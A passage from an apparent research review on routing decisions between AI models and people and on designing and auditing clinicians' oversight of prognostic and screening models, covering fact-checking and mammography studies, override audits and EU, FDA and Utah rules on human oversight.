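Rishub Jain also led a follow-up with a different team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long texts and detecting deception. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the people were again online workers.

The team left one dataset out of the routing test because the AI was right on 98.3% of it. They fitted the thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the study had only a 5.4% probability of detecting it.

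| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, cases it was least sure about | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People, same cases | 71.3% | 28.4% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

The third and fourth rows explain most of the difference. In both studies the AI did much worse when it was unsure, so its confidence was somewhat informative. The fact-checkers beat the AI on those cases, but the workers in the second study did even worse than the AI. Many of the second study's questions came from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which the AI scored 19% and the workers 12%. Sending such a question to someone with no training in the subject was unlikely to help, whereas a fact-checker could at least look for a better web page.

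The workers were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The actual rules found almost none of those questions. The failure was worst on the three deception datasets, where the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. One of these was also the only dataset on which people beat the AI, by 83.3% to 81.7%.

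Xu and colleagues also showed workers the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least sure about. The workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the latter increase was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from workers adopting the AI's correct answers, which routing could have used without asking the workers.

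Clinicians are experts, so they are probably more like the fact-checkers than like members of the public answering graduate-level science questions. But a hospital has to check this by comparing its clinicians with its model on the patients it would send to the clinicians.

### Deferring to radiologists

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) applied learning to defer to medical images. Its system, CoDoC, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with any existing AI because it needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for past patients. From these it estimates, for each possible score, whether the clinicians or the AI would do better. It then defers to the clinicians at the scores where they have the advantage.

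CoDoC smooths its estimates, so that patients with similar scores count as evidence about each other. Another method is to try many thresholds and keep the ones that worked best on past patients. When few of those patients had the disease, many thresholds fit equally well, and some will fail on new patients. CoDoC did better than this method with fewer than about 1,000 cases, and the two gave nearly identical results with plenty of data.

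The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| | Share of cancers found | Share of other women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
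| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduced false alarms, CoDoC did better than the AI and the radiologists on both measures, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The other setting is harder to judge because it found more cancers than the radiologists, but false alarms rose from 39 to 49 per 1,000 women without cancer. Dvijotham and colleagues counted the false alarm rate as no worse because the rise was within their margin of five percentage points, which would have allowed false alarms to more than double.

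In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems but did not improve on the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers fitted CoDoC to the test patients themselves and allowed it to send up to ten separate ranges of scores to radiologists. Even then there was almost nothing to gain. If a rule fitted to the test patients can't beat the model on those same patients, a rule fitted to other patients and based on the same scores won't either. Any hospital with past forecasts and outcomes could run this check before it adopts routing.

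#### From simulations to real patients

The CoDoC results came from simulations using radiologists' old readings. In practice, radiologists would know that the AI had been unable to decide, which could change how they read. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied a similar arrangement with clinicians who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the model withheld some of its predictions, its errors did less harm overall, but clinicians missed more patients who had the condition. The researchers checked that participants understood a withheld prediction to mean only that they should decide for themselves, but some may still have taken it as reassurance that the patient did not have the condition.

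A prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women tested routing during real screening. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI removed about two-thirds of the mammograms from radiologists' lists because it rated them as low-risk. The Institut national du cancer, France's cancer agency, reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and that cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. However, the share of women recalled for further tests also rose by 14.8%, which may explain some of the extra cancers found. With tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, workload fell by about as much, while detection and recalls stayed stable. That is good evidence that routing can save work without losing accuracy, but not that it improves accuracy.

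A randomised Swedish trial more cautiously used AI only to decide whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, so a radiologist still read every one. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. Chance could explain the difference, but the AI group does not seem to have done worse.

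Thresholds can also stop working when a model moves to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 British sites installed Google's mammography AI, the data differed from what the system had processed before, and the thresholds needed recalibrating. Routing cases with an outdated threshold changes both the accuracy of the forecasts and the number of cases clinicians must handle.

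### Routing forecasts of death

Fact-checking and cancer screening, unlike prognosis, deal with questions that already have an answer. The same formula for the gain applies to prognosis, but the 1.6-point gain in fact-checking can't be used to estimate how large the gain in prognosis would be.

Prognosis seems to offer enough cases in which clinicians are right and the model is wrong. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), three intensive care clinicians and an AI agent forecast deaths from the records of 72 patients. The agent's 90-day forecasts were wrong for 33 patients, and at least two of the three clinicians were right about 13 of those, or 18% of all 72. The clinicians saw only the records, so doctors at the bedside might have caught more of its errors. Among the palliative care patients in PiPS2, the clinicians' agreed forecast was right and the model wrong for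 15%. Both shares are well above the 8.9% in the study of nine datasets.

It is less clear that a rule could find those patients. A fact-checking AI may be unsure because it missed a web page that a person could find, but a prognostic model's 50% risk may be the best forecast anyone could make. Low confidence is therefore likely to be a worse guide in prognosis than it was in fact-checking.

An ordinary confidence threshold is almost useless when the outcome is rare. Only 1.4% of the surgical patients in SNAP-2 died, so a model could give a typical patient a more than 98% chance of surviving. A rule that consulted clinicians only when the model's confidence fell below 62% would almost never consult them. It would make more sense to consult them about patients whose risk is close to the point at which treatment changes. If a hospital offers critical care once the risk reaches 5%, a clinician's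 forecast is most likely to matter for patients to whom the model gives a risk of perhaps 2% to 10%.

This could save clinicians a lot of time. In the intensive care study, a clinician's forecast took a median of 3.4 minutes and the agent's took about two seconds. At that rate, clinicians would need more than five and a half hours a day to forecast for 100 patients, but only 51 minutes to forecast for 15 of them.

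On a ward, the timing of the request also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that waiting may make it clearer whether a system needs help, but the chance to act may pass in the meantime. If a model requests a nurse's opinion ten minutes before a cardiac arrest, the answer will come too late to be of much use, even if the model's uncertainty estimate was correct.

The findings on assistance probably partly apply here. A doctor who receives a difficult patient could see the abnormal results and recent changes that the model picked out, but not its predicted risk. That would avoid the double-counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists, to the extent that seeing the prediction causes it. But the evidence helped the fact-checkers only while they were fairly new to the task. Experienced intensive care doctors already know which results to look for, so junior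 doctors or doctors new to the patient may benefit more.

### When nobody knows who is better

Routing depends on knowing whether the clinician or the model does better on each kind of patient, and a hospital with a new model doesn't know this yet. Byun and Wilder proved that someone who knows only a minimum for an AI's accuracy may be unable to guarantee any gain from its forecasts if its errors are positively correlated with their own. In their basic model, when noise accounts for 20% of the variance in the person's forecasts, a gain is guaranteed only if the covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth is sure to be more than five times the covariance between the two sets of errors.

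They also construct a rule for yes-or-no decisions that works much like routing. It overrides the person's decision only when doing so would be better even under the most pessimistic assumption about the AI's accuracy. In simulations, the rule reverted to the person's decisions as the person's and the AI's errors became more strongly correlated.

Those results concern what a person can guarantee without data on the AI's accuracy. Enough data eventually solves the problem, but a rule learned from too few patients can be worse than no rule. Suppose a hospital sorts its patients into many equally common kinds. For one kind in five, clinicians are right 70% of the time and the model 65%. For the rest, the model is right 70% of the time and clinicians 65%. The hospital assigns each kind of patient to whichever forecaster has been right more often for that kind so far.

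If the two forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, the hospital will choose the wrong forecaster about a third of the time when it has 30 past patients of each kind. Its forecasts will be 0.7 points less accurate than if it had used the model for everyone. With 300 past patients of each kind, it will choose wrongly about one time in ten and gain 0.5 points out of a possible 1.

A hospital with few past cases should therefore sort patients into a few broad groups instead of many narrow ones, and assign each group to the forecaster that is better overall until there is good evidence for a change. A known gap in the model's data can be part of that evidence. If the model has no information about frailty, for example, the hospital has reason to expect clinicians to do better with frail patients even before it has 300 of them to count.

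## Designing human oversight of prognostic models

Hospitals that use a model for most forecasts will usually still keep a clinician responsible for each patient, with the power to overrule the model. In the experiments on assisted judgement, people often used that power badly when the model was the better forecaster. A hospital can reduce these errors by deciding when clinicians see the model's forecast and what justifies changing it, and by checking later whether their changes helped.

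### From first forecast to final forecast

The doctor would record a 70% risk of death for the man with pneumonia before seeing the model's 40%, which keeps the two forecasts separate. Jain and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people are less prone to over-rely on an AI when they have to decide before seeing its advice. The main drawback is the time it takes clinicians, about three minutes per forecast in one intensive care study. A hospital could request forecasts only for patients near a treatment threshold and a random sample of the others. Including the sample would still let it compare its clinicians with the model across all patients.

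The software would then pool the two forecasts, using a rule the hospital has tested on other patients. With the weights from the earlier example, the pooled risk would be 44%. A fixed rule is useful because even well-prepared radiologists counted shared evidence twice when they combined forecasts in their heads. However, someone has to refit the rule as treatment improves. If the pooled forecast doesn't beat the recalibrated model's on new patients, the hospital should use the model's forecast alone.

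Pooling can lead doctors to count their own opinion twice. A doctor who forecast 70% and sees a pooled figure of 44% may raise it because their own forecast was higher, but the 44% already includes that forecast. The screen should make this clear.

A second clinician would review any case where the two forecasts differ widely. Boeck and colleagues treated disagreement between staff and the score as a sign of an uncertain prognosis, and a review is a small burden compared with withdrawing treatment from someone who would have lived. But the physician and the model disagreed about 34% of the older people with diabetes, and the interns and the Rothman Index disagreed on 18% of patient-days. At ten minutes each, reviews at those rates would take three to six hours for every 100 forecasts. The hospital could review only the disagreements that might change treatment. Forecasts of 3% and 8% fall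 on different sides of a 5% threshold for critical care, while a patient with forecasts of 50% and 60% would probably get the same care either way.

The hospital should also review a few patients for whom the physician's and the model's forecasts agree. Of the older people with diabetes who died within five years, about a quarter were patients whom both had expected to live.

The reviewer's most useful question is what the doctor knows that the model lacks. To answer it, the doctor needs to see the model's inputs for this patient and when each was recorded. If an input is wrong or out of date, it is best to correct it and run the model again. The doctor may also know a fact that the model doesn't use, for example that the patient could hardly leave his chair before he fell ill. Nurses are worth asking too because, as Boeck and colleagues point out, they know more about patients' lives, although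 they usually don't know all the examination results.

The pool already gives weight to doctors' forecasts because doctors know things the model doesn't. Adjusting the pooled forecast further makes sense only if a fact is more decisive than usual, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Clinicians who are asked for a reason can nearly always think of one afterwards, and some useful knowledge is hard to put into words, as nurses' worry shows. A hospital should therefore let clinicians override on a general impression, at least at first, and label those overrides as such.

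The last step is to log every override with its reason, the original forecasts and the patient's outcome, which requires following patients after they leave hospital. Doctors may worry that the log will be used to blame them, and might then stop overriding even when they should. The hospital can reassure them by using the log to judge kinds of override instead of individual doctors, most of whom will have too few overrides to judge.

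All of this takes effort, and Ferrario and colleagues warn that gains which depend on constant monitoring or long deliberation may shift the burden onto users. A hospital with a good model and busy doctors might reasonably skip the pooling and reviews, but it should still keep the log.

### Auditing the overrides

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 1,000 patients will die within 30 days and is right about 850. Clinicians see its forecasts and override 120, correcting 50 errors and replacing 70 right forecasts with wrong ones. The final forecasts are right for 850 + 50 − 70 = 830 patients, 20 fewer than if the clinicians had overridden none.

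The clinicians caught a third of the model's 150 errors but also overruled 8% of its correct forecasts. Because the model was right far more often than it was wrong, that 8% came to more forecasts than the 50 errors they caught. If the hospital reported only the errors caught, the clinicians' oversight would look better than it was.

The hospital shouldn't ban overrides yet, because the result could be luck. If overrides were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 50 to 70 would still occur about 8% of the time. The clinicians' true success rate when overriding could be between about 33% and 51%.

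An average can also hide overrides that work. Here are the same 120 overrides, grouped by the reason the clinician gave before anyone knew the outcome. The numbers are invented.

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model does not use | 40 | 28 | 12 | +16 |
| The same facts, read differently | 56 | 14 | 42 | −28 |
| General impression | 24 | 8 | 16 | −8 |

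Clinicians did well when they overrode the model using information it lacked, and badly when they reinterpreted data it already had. Accepting only the first kind of override would have given 866 correct forecasts, more than the model alone. Overrides based on general impressions were right 8 times and wrong 16 times, but that is too little evidence for a decision, since chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. A cautious hospital would therefore disallow only the reinterpretations, which would have given 858 correct forecasts.

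That rule has to work on new patients before anyone relies on it. A split as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur by chance about 2% of the time in one group of 40, about 5% of the time in at least one of three such groups, and about 28% of the time in at least one of 20. The hospital should therefore choose a few categories in advance, such as the reason for the override, the ward and the type of illness. Clinicians will learn which reason gets an override accepted, so they should have to record the specific fact behind each override, and someone should check a sample of these records.

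The number of overrides needed depends on how far the clinicians' success rate is from 50%. The table shows how many overrides give an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True share of overrides that are right | Overrides needed | Patients needed if clinicians override 12% | Patients needed if clinicians override 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | about 390 | about 1,200 |
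| 60% | 194 | about 1,600 | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 782 | about 6,500 | about 20,000 |

In the example, doctors overrode the model for 4% of patients because of a fact it didn't use. If 70% of those overrides are right, the hospital could confirm that they help with about 1,200 more patients. If only 55% are right, it may never be able to confirm this, but the gain would be only about four correct forecasts per 1,000 patients. Confirming that overrides as a whole do harm would take about 280 overrides, from 2,300 patients, at the observed success rate of 42%. These figures assume that each override is separate evidence, but if two doctors make most of the overrides, the hospital will learn mainly about those two doctors.

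The log of overrides doesn't show when a clinician made a correct forecast and then deferred to a model that was wrong. The model and the final forecast were both wrong for 100 patients, and the clinician may have been right at first about some of them. If that happened 30 times, the clinicians knew more than their overrides suggest, and a pooling rule might be able to use that knowledge. This is another reason to record clinicians' first forecasts.

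When forecasts are probabilities, an audit can compare Brier scores instead of counting right and wrong answers. Suppose doctors raise the forecast risk of death for a group of patients from 44% to 70%. That improves the Brier score only if more than 57% of those patients die, because 57% is midway between the two forecasts. The audit should also look at subgroups separately because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, an overall gain can hide a failure in one of them.

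### When one error is worse than the other

The audit described so far weights all errors equally. In intensive care, a false forecast of death can lead a family and a doctor to stop treatment that would have worked. If they do, the patient dies and the forecast looks right, so the error is both irreversible and self-fulfilling. Failing to forecast a death can mean weeks of painful, futile treatment and the loss of a chance to die at home. This is also a serious harm, but doctors can usually reconsider treatment the next day.

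Here are the 120 overrides again, sorted by direction.

| Model's forecast | Clinician's forecast | Overrides | Errors fixed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Survival | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Survival | Death | 75 | 25 | 50 |

Overall, the clinicians made 25 more false forecasts of death than the model alone would have, and missed 5 fewer deaths. The overrides are therefore worth having only if missing a death is more than five times as bad as falsely predicting one.

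That could easily be true if the forecasts decide only who gets a critical care bed. A hospital that offers one at a 5% risk of death is in effect treating a missed death as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that would consider stopping ventilation only at a risk of 95% or more is treating a false forecast of death as 19 times as bad as a missed one. The same overrides could therefore help with one decision and be very harmful for the other. Each decision would have its own cut-off, so the hospital would have to audit each separately.

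The hospital can also set different rules for overriding forecasts of death and forecasts of survival. A single doctor might be allowed to change "death" to "survival", while the opposite change would need a second opinion before anyone limits treatment. If the hospital had accepted only changes to "survival", the final forecasts would have been right for 855 patients, with 25 fewer false forecasts of death than the model and 20 more missed deaths. BioVent gives some reason for this caution, since staff there were too pessimistic about the patients they considered most at risk. But the cancer studies found mostly the opposite bias, so an oncology clinic might want to make it easier to change "survival" to "death".

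Self-fulfilling forecasts can distort this audit too. If a clinician changes a forecast from "survival" to "death" and then withdraws treatment, and the patient dies, the log will record the change as a corrected error. The hospital should mark these deaths and check how the results change without them.

### What oversight is for

Accuracy is only one reason to have a person check a model's forecasts. A person who doesn't improve average accuracy may still be useful for another reason, but each reason calls for a different oversight arrangement.

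A model's forecasts can go wrong because of a rare fault or a change in patients. A software update might start feeding the model blood results in the wrong units, or a hospital might open a transplant unit whose patients are unlike those the model was trained on. A clinician may notice within hours that the forecasts have become absurd, while comparing 30-day forecasts with actual deaths takes at least a month.

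This doesn't justify letting clinicians change every forecast. Suppose the model fails for 1% of patients, and its accuracy on them drops from 85% to 40%. If clinicians catch the failure and get 75% of those forecasts right, they add 0.35 percentage points to overall accuracy. Their ordinary overrides, at the rate in the audit, lower it by about 2 points. The hospital would do better to restrict clinicians' power to alter individual forecasts and give them an easy way to report a fault and have the model switched off.

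A sudden rise in overrides can be an early warning. If clinicians normally override 24 of 200 forecasts a week, chance alone would produce 40 or more in only about one week in a thousand. A hospital that saw this many could investigate straight away, even if most of its clinicians' overrides are wrong, because the warning comes from the change in how often they disagree with the model.

A family deserves to hear from a person who can explain the decision and answer for it, even if that person doesn't improve the forecast. But it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for a forecast they had only ten seconds to check, or that hospital policy discouraged them from changing.

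Whether a man with pneumonia should stay on the ventilator depends on his values as well as his risk of death. Given a perfectly calibrated 40% risk, one patient would accept months of rehabilitation for a 60% chance of survival, and another would refuse. Somebody has to find out what the patient wants, or ask his family if he can't say. This is the strongest reason to keep a clinician involved, and it would remain even if the model became far better than any doctor. It is also a reason to keep the forecast separate from the patient's wishes. If a doctor raises the forecast to 90% because the patient wouldn't want to live with severe disability, the family may think he is almost certain to die, when the question is whether he would want to survive with that disability.

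### Can nominal oversight do harm?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight. For example, European data protection law restricts significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing, and Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make matters worse because the promise of human review makes faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt. Agencies and vendors can then blame errors on the employee who was supposed to catch them.

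The hospital in the audit could truthfully tell patients that a doctor checks every forecast, and most would find that reassuring, even though the checking made the forecasts less accurate. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

Green wrote mainly about courts, welfare offices and similar agencies, so the argument may apply less to medicine. A hospital learns whether most of its patients lived, so it can test the people who oversee its models more easily than a welfare office can, but this helps only if it runs the test. Testing is hardest for decisions to stop treatment, where the stakes are highest, because nobody can learn whether the patient would have survived if treatment had continued.

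Whether people can oversee a model well depends on how the oversight is designed. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved on the AI when they received only the cases where its confidence was low. However, the AI's evidence stopped helping them as they gained practice, which suggests that a hospital can't test its arrangement once and assume it will keep working.

Human oversight can also support accountability and respect for the patient's values, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. But these benefits don't justify a hospital's claim that its doctors make the model safe. If the doctors are there to explain forecasts and discuss treatment, the hospital should say so and find another way to protect patients from the model's errors.

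Green would allow both algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval before starting. Requiring public approval for every hospital's risk score seems excessive to us, especially for one as simple as NEWS. The requirement for evidence is much harder to argue against, and an override audit is an inexpensive way to meet it.

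### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the official text, such systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
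- stay aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop the system.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most prognostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device will fall under the later date. A design already on the market by then won't have to meet the requirements until it changes significantly. The European Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection and can replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14.

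Article 14 doesn't require evidence that the overseer improves results. A regulator could argue that oversight which makes forecasts worse is not "effective", but the article's detailed list describes what overseers can do, and the clinicians in the audit could have met every item on it. The regulation that postponed these rules also rewrote the Act's duty on staff training, so companies and hospitals must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

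It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the item on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much responsibility on the companies that provide AI, when the system's design and the setting where people use it also cause the bias. A company can warn doctors about over-reliance in its manual, but it can't control how many patients they have to see in an hour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to check whether oversight meets the Act's requirements. For prognosis, an audit using cases with known outcomes would be a good start.

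In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives non-binding guidance on which software qualifies. Exempt software must meet four criteria: it must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with ordinary medical information, it must support a professional's decision instead of directing it, and it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

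Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January, includes two examples of software that predicts death. One estimates the risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, to help patients and doctors plan. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements on software like this if it meets the other criteria. The other program predicts death in hospital from nearly real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, and remains a regulated device.

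The FDA's reason is that clinicians in a hurry don't have time to review the basis for a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. On this view, human review is a weak safeguard for deterioration alerts that automatically summon a rapid response team. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the version issued on 6 January, notes that the FDA still left "time-critical" undefined. In the later version's examples, software that forecasts the next 24 hours is a device and software that forecasts 90 days ahead is potentially exempt, but many intensive care forecasts fall between 24 hours and 90 days.

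The guidance recommends that developers describe the model's data and validation in plain language and tell the user about missing or unexpected inputs. That would help a doctor work out what the model lacks. The guidance also says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice as intended. But it doesn't recommend collecting evidence that clinicians who review the advice forecast better than the software alone.

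This comes close to the loophole that Green describes. The software is exempt from regulation as a device partly because a doctor can review its advice, yet nobody has to show that the review catches errors. The exemption may still be sensible for simple scores, since regulating every formula would be expensive and doctors could calculate many of them by hand. It is harder to defend for a complex machine-learning model whose reasoning a doctor can't really follow, however clear the description.

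### Loosening review with experience

Utah has a more gradual approach to AI that prescribes medicines. In October 2026, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the state approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe three stages for this kind of pilot:

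1. Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. After hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, the company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact. The AI must also have caught every "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that should have blocked a prescription.
3. In the long term, physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a reported harm or disagreement.

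After a serious failure, the system returns to full review. An earlier pilot, which lets an AI from Legion Health renew existing prescriptions, has stricter targets. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked Utah to suspend another renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The state has since raised the number of prescriptions Doctronic needs to advance from 250 in total to 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record with one group can't hide problems with another. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026)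 objects more broadly that human review under such schemes becomes episodic instead of continuous. This is a loss if the reviewers are catching errors, but continuous review may achieve little if they approve almost everything.

The staged approach would suit prognosis, but agreement with physicians would be the wrong test. In the audit, clinicians overrode 12% of the model's forecasts, so the model would have failed Utah's test of 95% agreement even though it was more accurate than the final forecasts. A bad model could pass if tired physicians approved whatever it suggested. Prescribing may have no better standard, but a prognosis can eventually be checked against the patient's outcome, so a hospital can make each stage depend on the model's accuracy and calibration.

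A hospital might begin by collecting clinicians' forecasts for every patient. Once an audit shows where those forecasts help, the hospital could collect them only for those cases, for patients whose forecast from the model is near a treatment threshold, and for a random 10% of the rest. If the model's calibration worsened or clinicians began overriding it much more often, the hospital would go back to collecting forecasts for every patient. Decisions to withdraw treatment should stay with clinicians and families at every stage, because they depend on what the patient wants.

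Random samples often miss rare failures. If a fault affects 1% of patients and the hospital reviews 100 cases, there is a 37% chance that none of them will show it. Clinicians therefore also need a quick way to report any forecast that looks wrong, whether or not the patient is in the sample.
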